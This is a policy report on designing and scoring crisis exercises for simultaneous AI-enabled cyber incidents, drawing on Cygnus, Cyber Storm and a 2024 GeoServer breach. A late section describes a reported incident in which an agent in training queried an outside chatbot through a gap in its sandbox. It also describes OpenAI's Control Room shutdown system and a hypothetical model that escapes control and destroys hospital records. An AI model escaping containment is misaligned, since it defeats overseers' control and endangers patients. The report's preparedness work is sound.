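In July 2024 intruders broke into a large US federal agency through GeoServer, a program for publishing maps. CISA, which helped with the response, published an account in September 2025 without naming the agency.

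The flaw in GeoServer became public on 30 June, and the intruders used it to enter one server on 11 July. Four days later the agency's security software detected one of their tools, but staff missed the alert. The intruders entered a second server on 24 July. Staff noticed them on 31 July, contained the intrusion and asked CISA for help.

The agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. Staff could not give CISA remote access to the system that collected the agency's logs, so CISA's investigators could not see all the evidence at first. The investigators also had to wait for an internal board to approve their monitoring tools. The agency had not tested its plan for a long time, and CISA judged that a tabletop exercise could have revealed these obstacles.

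An exercise could have exposed the access problem if someone had asked how the outside investigators would log in, instead of only promising to call them. CISA does not say how long the delays lasted, so their effect is unclear. Practicing the plan would not have kept the intruders out, because the deadline for federal agencies to fix the flaw had not passed when the intruders entered the second server. But if the same flaw had let intruders into 20 agencies, each agency that needed a board meeting before granting access would have kept scarce investigators waiting.

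The table compares the four explanations across these cases.

| Case | Did anyone record the lesson? | Was there an owner and a budget? | Did it fit the real event? | Had the people left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, 2016 | Yes, 12 actions | No owner | Closely, but on a far smaller scale | Unclear |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Yes, 22 lessons | Owners, but too few staff | Partly | Some, though senior officials stayed |
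| Pam, 2004 | Yes, in a draft plan | Too little money for follow-up | Very closely | Probably a minor cause |
| GeoServer, 2024 | No, because nobody tested the plan | Did not arise | Did not arise | Unknown |

### How many lessons lead to changes?

Inquiries usually follow failures, so three cases that were investigated are a poor guide to exercises in general. *Use of After Action Reports (AARs)* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) reviews a wider range of cases, using American after-action reports on real emergencies from a national online library. Agencies in different places reported the same problems in different kinds of emergency, and weaknesses in how they wrote the reports limited what others could learn from them.

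This is evidence that problems are common, but not that agencies ignore their own findings. A county that reported a communication failure may have fixed it the next month. The library would not show the fix, so someone has to go back and check.

After nearly four years, British officials found that they had fully addressed eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus, or 36%. GAO could confirm that 64% of the corrective actions from the first Cyber Storm exercise were complete after about two and a half years. The two figures are not comparable, because GAO asked for proof while British officials assessed their own work, and an action can be anything from holding a meeting to rebuilding a care system. Neither figure measures whether the completed actions made a response better.

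### Benefits that no audit records

Defenders of exercises reply that such counts miss much of the value, because players meet the people they will later need. Baroness Anderson, a government minister, told the Lords in January 2026 that part of the purpose was to make sure people "know each other", which had not always worked in the pandemic, according to Parallel Parliament. The argument is reasonable, and the GeoServer agency might have solved its access problem sooner if its staff had already worked with CISA. But a working relationship ends when either person changes jobs, so this benefit suffers most from staff turnover.

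Cygnus also produced a benefit that the audit did record. The exercise persuaded officials that a severe pandemic would need emergency legal powers, so they drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, including a clause for closing schools. The bill became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. In the early stages of Covid-19, the prison service also used plans it had made after Cygnus. These claims come from officials who had reason to list successes, but the Inquiry, which was much more critical, also counted the draft bill as completed work.

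The bill was useful even though its drafters had the wrong virus in mind, because a power to close schools does not depend on which disease is spreading. The antiviral stockpile, however, was specific to influenza. An organisation with time for only a few corrective actions could start with ones that help in several scenarios, such as securing legal powers, giving outsiders permission to read its logs, or listing people who can approve spending at night.

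### Which follow-up arrangements have evidence behind them?

The evidence comes from comparing cases, since none of these investigations set one follow-up arrangement against another in a controlled way.

The evidence is clearest for giving each lesson a named owner. Officials finished some of the Cygnus lessons, which had owners. The actions from Alice had no owners, and the most relevant ones stayed undone. Owners also need time to do the work. After Cygnus, departments assigned people to the lessons and then moved them to Yellowhammer. In a year with many emergencies, an owner whom managers can call away to each one will make little progress, so at least one person should stay on the work when others leave. Making one person responsible for each lesson is probably also better than sharing it among seven departments, although the audit can't prove that sharing caused the delay.

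The evidence for deadlines is weaker. The readiness board missed its deadline by at least a year, with little apparent consequence. Deadlines are still worth setting because, if someone publishes them, outsiders can see when work is late.

The case for public tracking rests mostly on what happened without it. The audit of Cygnus became public only after the pandemic, too late for care homes or councils to ask about the unfinished work. GAO published its count for Cyber Storm while the department could still act on it. The UK has since started a dashboard of progress on the Inquiry's recommendations, and the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) page was last updated on 27 November 2026. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) update describes a "Lessons Matrix" and a "Cold Case" review that will check whether anyone acted on old debrief reports. It is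 too early to know whether these schemes work. They could have the same flaw as the Cygnus audit if officials can mark a lesson complete by writing a paper about it.

Only retesting can show whether a correction works, but it doesn't ensure that anyone makes the correction. British exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly found the same gaps in testing, isolation and hospital capacity. Small, frequent tests look more promising than another large exercise. Public Health England, for example, ran twice-yearly tests of the service that would distribute influenza antivirals. The agency with the GeoServer breach could have asked CISA to try reading its logs on an ordinary workday. If the login had failed, the person responsible could have fixed it and asked CISA to try again the following week.

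## What should an exercise with many simultaneous AI incidents contain, and how should it be scored?

Retesting a correction helps only if the exercise simulates the right kind of emergency. British planners rehearsed for an influenza pandemic but faced a coronavirus, and AI is harder to forecast than viruses. An exercise should therefore cover several kinds of crisis that call for different responses, hide from the players which kind they face, and record their actions as numbers that organisers can compare across exercises.

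### Choosing scenarios without a forecast

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for the ones at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no estimate of likelihood. It considers four kinds of AI crisis: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over an AI system, and dangerous concentrations of power.

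For each kind, they choose three dimensions with two options each and look for scenarios to fit all eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the dimensions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. If several scenarios fit one combination, they take the more severe ones.

Covering every combination of dimensions guards against a mistake that American planners made in the 2000s. They used 15 national scenarios to decide which capabilities the country needed, and because 12 of the scenarios involved terrorism, the resulting list gave too much weight to terrorism. The choice of dimensions can also introduce bias, but critics can at least see which dimensions the planners chose and argue for others.

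The researchers then rate possible government actions, such as cutting off access to a dangerous model, against each scenario. They answer yes or no to whether the scenario creates a need for the action, whether a competent government could take it in time without having prepared, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how much the action helps and how much harm it does, each on a three-point scale.

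Finally, a decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which an action helps at least somewhat and does no severe harm. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which the action changes the outcome. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Under the strict rule, however, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model already in use. Coordination seems to help almost everywhere but rarely resolves a crisis on its own, so an exercise should also check whether anything was repaired.

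These rankings are only illustrative. The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and supplied the ratings itself instead of asking a large panel of experts. Ratings for actions that no government has ever taken are informed guesses. Rating one scenario at a time also hides the main problem with concurrent incidents, because a capability that helps in every scenario may still run out when two happen together. The method for choosing scenarios is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the ratings.

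### Eight versions of one crisis

Organisers could vary simultaneous incidents by whether they share a cause or merely coincide, whether they are deliberate or accidental, and whether the defenders' own AI tools are working. The second dimension, intent, is on Mengesha and colleagues' list. The other two are a new proposal that nobody has tested.

| | Cause | Intent | Defenders' AI tools | Example |
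|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Common | Deliberate | Working | One group uses AI to break into 24 organisations through the same flaw |
| B | Common | Deliberate | Down | Intruders sabotage a model that both the victims and the responders use |
| C | Common | Accidental | Working | A rushed fix for a flaw that AI found crashes its users' computers |
| D | Common | Accidental | Down | A bad update to a shared model disrupts hospitals and the responders' software |
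| E | Coincidence | Deliberate | Working | Unconnected gangs attack in the same week by different methods |
| F | Coincidence | Deliberate | Down | The same, while an unrelated outage stops the responders' software |
| G | Coincidence | Accidental | Working | Unrelated updates and AI tools fail in the same week |
| H | Coincidence | Accidental | Down | The same, and one of the failures affects the responders' software |

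Each dimension changes what responders should do. Searching for a common cause is useful only if there is one. After an accident, the software maker can safely publish everything it knows immediately, but during an attack it may have to withhold details. If the AI tools are down, somebody has to sort hundreds of reports by hand.

Organisers can also rate possible actions against each of the eight versions. Halting all software updates nationwide would help in version C but could be disastrous in version A, where updates close the hole the attackers are using. A paper list of open incidents would help in all eight. Under a no-regret rule the paper list comes first, and the exercise should test whether staff can keep one.

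Eight exercises are too many for most organisers, but just four, versions A, D, F and G, include every pairing of two circumstances exactly once, such as a deliberate attack while the tools are down. They could miss problems that arise only from a particular combination of all three. An organiser who can run only two could choose A and H, which differ in all three circumstances.

Organizers should choose at random which version of the exercise the players get, and every version should open with the same reports. In the Cyber Storm scenarios, a player who assumed that all the incidents were connected would always have been right. If half the versions include unrelated incidents, that assumption will be right only half the time.

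### The script

The script is for a two-and-a-half-day functional exercise. The table shows version C, in which the maker of a remote-access program has rushed out a fix for a flaw that an AI model found, and the fix crashes some computers. Eighteen of the 24 incidents come from the fix. The other six are unrelated, such as a burst pipe in a server room and an ordinary password theft.

| Time | What exercise control sends | Messages an hour |
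|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | Six organisations report crashed computers. A criminal gang boasts online that it attacked them | 10 |
| Day 1, afternoon | Six more incidents, two of them unrelated. Rumours spread on simulated social media | 20 |
| Day 2, morning | Twelve more incidents, four of them unrelated. The last clue to the cause arrives by 10:00, and the main conference line fails at 11:00 | 40 |
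| Day 2, afternoon | Three victims ask for the same specialist team | 20 |
| Day 3, morning | Players try their first repairs based on the cause they suspect, and learn by midday whether these work | 10 |
| Day 3, afternoon | No new events. Players and evaluators review what happened | 0 |

The load rises so that evaluators can see where coordination starts to break down. If players give every incident an owner at 20 messages an hour but lose track of several at 40, planners know roughly when to call in more staff. The numbers here are only a starting point, and organisers should adjust them after a trial run. The load falls again on the second afternoon so that players can practise recovering before play ends.

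The script should include rumours because officials have to answer them while handling everything else. In a recent exercise for NATO teams, described by the American think tank FDD (2026), a fictional country suffered power cuts, flooding and a banking failure at the same time. Ukrainian specialists played the attackers, who also ran AI-generated social media campaigns against the government.

The six unrelated incidents, included as distractors, should resemble the others on the surface. For example, several of their victims could use the same payroll supplier, which would tempt players to blame it. Whether such an overlap means anything depends on the supplier's market share. If 40% of all organisations use it, about 10 of any 24 victims will be customers by chance. If only 5% do, about one will be, and 10 would be strong evidence of a link. Players should be able to phone someone and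 ask for the supplier's market share, and evaluators should note whether anyone does.

**Clues split between organisations.** For decades, psychologists have studied how groups handle split information using a test called a hidden profile. Every member of a group knows the same few facts, which point to a wrong answer, and each member also holds a fact that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer only by combining these private facts. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* explains that members tend to repeat what everyone already knows, so the common facts come to seem more important than they are. A meta-analysis of 65 such studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that hidden-profile groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information.

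In version C, everyone knows that computers crashed overnight and that a gang has claimed responsibility. The remaining clues are split four ways:

- A hospital knows that its computers failed minutes after the remote-access program updated itself.
- The software maker knows that it sent the fix to only some of its customers that night.
- The police know that this gang has claimed other people's attacks before.
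- A water company knows that it runs the same program, had switched off automatic updates, and has had no trouble.

The water company's clue is the easiest to miss, because an organisation with nothing wrong has no reason to report. Players will get it only if somebody asks which organisations use the program without problems.

A puzzle like this is fair only if people can solve it when they have all the clues. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) kept a puzzle only if at least 80% of attempts succeeded with all the facts and at most 20% succeeded with one member's share. Only 57 of their 200 AI-written puzzles passed. Organisers could test their clues in the same way on a dozen people who won't take part in the exercise, and rewrite any set that fails.

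The same researchers tested people on three puzzles. Individuals with all the facts chose correctly 60% of the time. When the facts were split, people were right 13% of the time before discussion and 39% afterwards. Teams of AI agents also did worse with split facts. Across 15 models, they averaged 30% on the full set of 65 puzzles, while a single agent with all the facts averaged 81%. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI assistants will connect the reports by themselves, even in the versions where the tools work. A simple set of rules for exchanging information improved the agents' results substantially. Human players might benefit from a similar rule, such as routinely asking each organisation what it knows that others may not.

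**The conference line fails** on the second morning, when players most need it. MITRE (2025), an American non-profit that does research for the government, warned after a tabletop exercise that voice calls may not last through a long outage and that there are few backup links between infrastructure operators and government. It also recommended ways to authenticate callers, because criminals can fake voices. Exercise control could test both problems by cutting the line and then phoning a water company with an imitation of a senior official's voice, used with that official's permission. A good response is to hang up and call back on a number already on file.

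The US Department of Energy already runs a smaller test of this kind, described in its *Connected Under Pressure*, in which organisations have to use their backup systems to reach another organisation that matters to their response. Planners could require each player to pass such a drill before the main exercise, so that players don't spend exercise time on basic problems such as a missing satellite phone charger.

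**Competing requests for one team.** On the second afternoon of the exercise, a hospital, a water company and a chemical plant all ask for the only available team that understands industrial control systems. The European Union could face the same problem if several countries asked its Cybersecurity Reserve for the same experts in the same week. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025), the reserve has a budget of €36 million and pays trusted private companies to help member states and EU institutions in major incidents. Evaluators should record who decided, how long it took, what reason they gave, and whether the victims who were turned down found out in time to seek help elsewhere.

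### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much these decisions matter. Six response teams face 24 incidents at once, and each incident takes one team two days. The teams finish six incidents every two days, so the work ends on day 8.

Suppose the players find the common cause at the end of day 2, when six incidents are finished and 18 are left. Knowing the cause cuts each remaining repair to half a day, so the six teams need three more rounds and finish after 3.5 days.

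If the link is false, the half-day fixes fail. The teams lose the same day and a half, and on day 3.5 they still have 18 incidents that take two days each. Those need another six days, so the work ends on day 9.5.

| What the players do | Last incident ends | Average wait per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every incident separately | Day 8 | 5.0 days |
| Find the true common cause on day 2 | Day 3.5 | 2.8 days |
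| Act on a false link and try the quick fix on all 18 | Day 9.5 | 6.1 days |
| Act on a false link but stop after the first six fixes fail | Day 8.5 | 5.4 days |

Acting on a correct link saves 4.5 days, while acting on a false one adds 1.5. If the aim is to finish sooner, the quick fix is worth trying when the chance that the link is real is above 1.5 / (1.5 + 4.5), or 25%. If the teams stop after the first round fails, they lose only half a day, and the threshold falls to 10%. Players therefore don't need to be sure before they act, provided they try the idea on a few victims and check the results.

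That conclusion holds only if failed fixes are obvious and harmless. If the quick fix wipes the records that investigators need, or appears to work and then fails a week later, a false link does much more harm. From one exercise to the next, exercise control can vary how obvious and harmful failed fixes are, so that players learn to consider what damage a wrong guess could do before they make one.

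Each two-day delay in finding the cause also pushes the finish back by a day and a half. The work ends on day 3.5 if responders find the cause on day 2, on day 5 if they find it on day 4, and on day 6.5 if they find it on day 6.

The example assumes that all 24 incidents share a cause. With the script's six distractors included, the teams can finish on day 5 if they sort the incidents correctly, or on day 5.5 if they try the quick fix on all 18. Reports arrive gradually over the first two days, but this doesn't affect the calculation because the teams are busy with the first six incidents until then.

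Players can stop at midday on day 3 instead of playing all eight days. By then, they have either found the cause or not, and they have seen whether the first fixes worked, so exercise control can calculate the finishing date. Stopping early leaves out the fatigue of a long emergency, which organisers would have to study separately.

### Five scores

Organisers should agree on the scoring criteria before play begins. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another also wants investigation and containment. Hospital drills show how much the criteria matter. Patient actors with symptoms of bird flu walked into clinics and emergency departments in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. In *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*,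 Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026) counted a drill as successful if staff masked and isolated the patient, however long it took. By that standard, 44 of 73 drills (60%) succeeded, but staff isolated the patient within the ten-minute target in only 25 (34%).

| Score | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time to a correct link | Hours from the moment the players together hold enough clues to the moment one of them tells the coordinators the true cause, with evidence |
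| False links | Incidents that players wrongly attribute to a common cause |
| Incidents without an owner | For each incident that any player knows about, the hours during which no named person is responsible for it |
| Duplicated requests | Requests that repeat one already made on behalf of the same victim, without telling the recipients |
| Contradictory public statements | Pairs of statements that are in force at the same time and give the public incompatible facts or instructions |

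The time players take to link the incidents correctly is counted from when the last necessary clue arrives, which in the script is 10:00 on day 2. Counting from the start of the exercise would penalise players for not finding the link before they had the clues they needed. In the versions with no common cause, the organisers should instead time how long players take to decide that the incidents are separate.

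A lucky guess can look like good analysis, so players should also state every few hours how likely they think a common cause is. These forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if there is a common cause and 0 if there isn't. Lower scores are better. A player who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if there is a common cause and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if there isn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over several exercises, the scores help identify players who are confident and often wrong. Coordinators can also use the forecasts to judge whether the likelihood of a common cause has passed a threshold like the 25% in the worked example.

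The score should count missed links as well as false ones, because counting only false links would reward a team that linked nothing. Suppose 18 incidents come from the faulty fix, and players attribute 16 incidents to it, 14 of them correctly. They have made two false links and missed four true ones.

The ownership score is the total number of hours that incidents go without an owner. Five incidents that nobody owns for three hours each score 15, the same as one incident that nobody owns for 15 hours. Evaluators should also report the longest single gap, because leaving one hospital's incident without an owner for 15 hours may be worse than five short delays.

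A hospital that asks two response firms for help may be sensibly hedging, but the overlap causes trouble when both firms send a team because neither knows about the other. The definition of a duplicated request therefore excludes requests that disclose the overlap. Evaluators can also count duplicated requests to victims, such as when three agencies ask one victim the same questions.

Players can avoid contradicting one another in public by saying nothing, so evaluators should record when the public first received useful advice. Two people who don't know which players wrote the statements should judge separately whether each pair of statements conflicts, because this can be unclear, as with a warning to boil water and a reassurance that it is "safe for washing".

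Combining the five results into one grade would hide the trade-offs. Players who link incidents quickly may make more false links, and a team that clears every public statement with six offices may be consistent but very slow. The right balance depends on the emergency. The worked example treats a missed link as three times as bad as a false one, but in another emergency a false accusation against a foreign government could be the worst mistake.

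Recording these numbers by hand would need many evaluators. The INJECT Exercise Platform, free software developed by Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, can do part of this work. It sends injects either at a set time or when a team reaches a milestone, a true-or-false condition such as "the team has contacted the software maker" (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026, *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*). It also logs when each team reached each milestone and keeps the teams' emails. Most of the research that Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues reviewed in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024) covered exercises with a fixed sequence of events and no systematic data on learning.

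The developers ran 25 exercises on the platform for 743 people, mostly university students, so it has had little testing on senior officials. It also replaces real email and tools with simplified ones. Organisers could use it to log decisions while players use their own phones and an evaluator notes the calls.

### Testing whether the exercise helps

Scores show how well people did in an exercise, but not whether the exercise made them better. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports that four Swiss hospital pharmacies completed 69% of the expected actions in one exercise and 84% in another at least four months later. The time they needed to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. All four wrote or improved a disaster plan after the first exercise, which probably helped. But there was no comparison group of pharmacies that skipped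 the first exercise, so the researchers could not separate its effect from growing familiarity with the format or other changes in those months.

A lottery would solve much of this. The organisers could proceed as follows:

1. Sort willing organisations into groups of six that would have to work together in a real emergency.
2. Draw lots to decide which half of the groups take part in the exercise.
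3. Ask the other groups to spend the same number of hours studying and discussing the response plan.
4. About three months later, give every group a new scenario from a version that none of them has played.
5. Have evaluators who don't know which groups exercised score the results.
6. Afterwards, offer the exercise to the groups that only studied.

It is better to compare an exercise with studying the plan than with doing nothing, because officials need to know whether the exercise beats a cheaper use of the same time. Studying may work well. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, a review of disaster training, includes research in which lectures improved preparedness, though adding tabletop exercises improved it more. The groups that study should also get a short introduction to the exercise format. Otherwise, the groups that did the exercise may do better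 only because they know how to use the software and what an inject looks like.

The lottery has to assign whole groups, because coordination happens between organisations. The sample is therefore smaller, since it counts groups rather than organisations. Organisers need about 17 groups on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation at the usual significance level. If the time to a correct link has a standard deviation of about three hours across groups, that difference is three hours. Detecting an improvement of an hour and a half with the same probability would take about 64 groups on each side.

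An experiment with 34 groups of six would need 204 organisations, about as many as took part in Cyber Storm in 2024. A national exercise of that size could also serve as an experiment if its organisers split the players into parallel groups. The INJECT software can run 100 teams at once, so it would not be the limit. A trial could use a half-day version of the script, since few organisations would spend two and a half days on it twice.

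Hospitals have run such trials, but participants drop out. *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?* randomly assigned 26 intensive care teams in northern Sweden to receive the training or not, separately at each of two hospitals. Only 20 teams completed the follow-up, 11 with the training and nine without, mostly because of scheduling and workload. Dropouts can distort the result if the busiest teams leave one side more often than the other. Organisers should start with more groups than they need, and analyse each group on the side it was assigned to, even if some members missed the exercise.

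Trials like this are rare. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings* reviews simulation training for medical teams, and only one of the studies it includes assigned participants at random. Even a successful trial would show only that exercises improve performance in a later exercise, but that is still more than anyone now knows about cyber exercises. If a real attack later struck both the half that exercised and the half that did not, the list of who exercised could be used to compare how they performed.

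### Realism and cost

An exercise should be realistic where realism affects the skill under test. To test coordination, organisers need real phone numbers, the people who would make the decisions in a real incident, and reports as messy as those victims send, but not a copy of every hospital's network. Similarly, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue in *Train as you fight* (2026) that in technical training, analysts can learn without an exact replica of their network as long as they apply the methods they would use in a real incident. They recommend testing the same skills in comparable exercises so that a leader can see, for instance, an analyst improve from 50% accuracy in four hours to 75% in three.

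The main resource the script above requires is people's time. If 200 people play for two and a half days, they use 500 working days, not counting planners and evaluators. A half-day version with the same number of players uses 100. The longer version is worth running occasionally because it tests shift handovers and overnight decisions, while organisers can run the short one often enough to retest fixes.

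An opponent who reacts to the players adds realism in the deliberate versions. In the congressional war game about Taiwan, CSIS had an AI agent adjust its attacks after each American move, partly by predicting the next one. This lets players practise against an enemy that adapts, but it makes groups harder to compare, because groups that choose differently will face different attacks. Organisers should use a fixed script for the randomised test and save the adaptive opponent for training.

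Vykopal and colleagues found that a discussion-based exercise loses its value without a facilitator to bring out disagreements or slow a group that agrees too quickly. A facilitator is especially important in an exercise about premature conclusions, so cutting the role to save resources would defeat the purpose.

### Surprise and trust

Players behave more naturally if they don't know a test is coming. In the bird flu drills, a coordinator at each facility knew about the drill, but the staff at the front desk did not know that the coughing patient was an actor. Reception staff asked their usual questions, and someone at the entrance asked about contact with sick or dead animals in only seven of 73 drills. If the drills had been announced, more staff would probably have looked up the right questions. But Kyaw and colleagues warn that some staff may have found out beforehand.

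Surprise exercises can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The day supervisor misunderstood who was taking part and was not in the room. Wiley (2018) told the US communications regulator in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* that the recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer, who later said he had heard only "this is not a drill", sent a real missile alert to phones, radios and televisions across the state. The agency sent a correction over the same systems 38 minutes later.

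One person could send the alert without a colleague's approval. The software listed tests and real alerts on the same screen and used the same question to confirm both, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The agency had not prepared a correction in advance. KSL's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* reports that the agency had also run six missile drills in the previous eight days, far more than is normal. According to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* (2018), the regulator's final report recommended drill wording that nobody could confuse with a real alert, and limits on which employees can change that wording.

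Secrecy between organisations causes a different problem. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) reports that in August 2018 the Democratic Party's national officials announced an apparent attempt to hack its voter database. Michigan Democrats had in fact hired a company to test the party's security. A surprise exercise for 24 organisations could cause the same confusion on a larger scale, because outsiders could not tell 24 simultaneous simulated incidents from a real crisis. A neighbouring hospital might disconnect its systems, or a real victim might wait for help behind the 24 simulated ones.

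For the full exercise, the organisers should therefore announce the dates but keep secret which version they will run. Players will know that something is going to happen, but not whether it has one cause, whether it is deliberate or whether their AI tools will work. Surprise is better suited to smaller tests, such as an unexpected call to a backup number during an agreed month. Each organisation should have one person who knows when the test will happen and can stop it.

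Every exercise message should start and end with the same label, and none should use words reserved for real alerts. Players should write public warnings in a system that cannot reach the public. Everyone should know a phrase that means a real emergency has begun. When someone uses it, play stops and the specialists go back to work. Organisers should expect to use that phrase, because real incidents in 2022 and 2024 prevented some of the people Cyber Storm needed from taking part.

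## What should governments and AI companies rehearse together?

Joint exercises should focus on four decisions that a government and an AI company would have to make together during a week of simultaneous AI-enabled incidents: whether to restrict a model that attackers are using, what the company may reveal about its users, who tells the public whether the incidents are connected, and which victims get scarce help. Neither can make all these decisions alone, because officials don't have the company's records and can't shut off its model themselves, and the company has no mandate to choose between helping a hospital and helping a power station.

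Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that a crisis began today and asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers could be used to stop the model. In their illustrative ratings, governments were less able to improvise actions that involve private AI systems.

### Restricting a model that hospitals also use

Suppose criminals are using one company's model to break into hospitals. Other hospitals use the same model to schedule staff, and security teams use it to find the intruders. The company could close the criminals' accounts, refuse hacking-related requests from everyone, limit the model to customers it has checked, or switch it off. Closing accounts would do the least damage, but the criminals could open new ones. Refusing hacking-related requests would also hamper the security teams, whose work often looks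 the same as the attackers'.

In the United States, the decision would mostly be the company's. CSIS points out that private firms do not have to cooperate with the government during a cyberattack unless certain regulations, contracts or emergency powers require it. A 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly noted that the state's AI bill, unlike an earlier one, did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. The EU has more formal power, since its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine one that refuses. Even there, the response in the first hours would probably depend on the company.

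OpenAI has published the most relevant example of what a company can do. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Monitoring software sends the identifier of a suspect job to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to temporarily stored permissions. If Control Room fails, research jobs stop.

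The 35-second shutdown starts only after someone decides to stop a job. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolated environment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitors caught it within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Some of that delay may have been technical, since OpenAI did not announce Control Room until November. If most of the delay was human, a faster shutdown mechanism would have saved little time.

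Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI says its customer services run on a more centralised system that it can already take offline in an emergency, 凤凰网 reports. Stopping everything when the control system fails is safe for a research job, but if the same rule applied to customer services, an internal fault at OpenAI would cause an outage at every hospital that relies on them.

An exercise should therefore test whether a company can restrict a model selectively. Suppose attackers are using the model to disable two hospitals an hour, and switching it off would delay them for six hours, until they moved to a downloadable model. Switching it off would spare 12 hospitals. If 600 others lost their scheduling software for those six hours, this would be worthwhile only if disabling a hospital did more than 50 times as much harm as taking away its scheduling software. If the company could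 keep the model running for 540 of the 600, the threshold would fall to five times as much harm.

To do that, the company has to know which of its customers are hospitals. Many hospitals will have bought their software from a supplier, so the company sees only the supplier's account. Exercise control could give the company an hour to name the essential services that a halt would cut off. OpenAI already vets some users for its Daybreak programme, which gives approved defenders more capable hacking tools than the public gets. A rehearsal could show whether these defenders keep their access when everyone else loses it, and whether a criminal could also get in with a stolen hospital password.

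### What a company may reveal about its users

The company has to identify the right accounts before it can close them. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users involved in cyberattacks, and 日本時事新聞 reports that they can combine evidence from several accounts. But they can't see accounts the same person has with a competitor.

A company could share technical signs of an attack, such as internet addresses and malicious code. It could also hand over the account holder's details or the full conversations with the model. Technical signs are enough to warn other victims, but police need names to arrest anyone. Conversations may reveal the attackers' next target, but if the company has flagged the wrong account, sharing them would expose an innocent customer's private business.

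American law treats these kinds of record differently. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects firms that share technical signs of a threat, provided they remove personal details unrelated to it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars communication services from voluntarily disclosing their customers' messages, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. It is unclear how far this law, written in the early days of email, covers conversations with an AI model. For users in Europe, data protection law also applies.

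A lawyer who is first asked to share user data at 3 a.m. during an attack will probably refuse or ask for a court order. Organisers could rehearse such requests without real user data by creating fictional customers at two AI companies, giving each company half of an attacker's traces, and timing how long the two take to match them. If the companies share technical signs in an hour but take two days to share account details, their lawyers know to draft an agreement on sharing account details before a real attack.

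### One event, several deadlines

New laws also require AI companies to report serious incidents. California's statute gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). New York's version, signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It requires a report to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

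The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of essential services, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's safety practices, including its response to incidents, align with European and Californian rules.

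One event can start all of these deadlines. For example, at 8 a.m. on a Monday in 2027, an AI company might learn that one of its models has escaped its control, is permanently destroying hospital records in California, New York and Germany, and has put patients' lives in danger. The German hospitals, which have their own deadlines under NIS2, the EU's network security directive, might notice at the same moment.

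| Deadline | Who reports | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | AI company | Police or another suitable authority in California and New York |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | German hospitals | Their national cyber authority, as an early warning |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | AI company | The EU's AI Office |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | AI company | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | German hospitals | Their national cyber authority, in more detail |
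| Tuesday of the third week | AI company | California's Office of Emergency Services |

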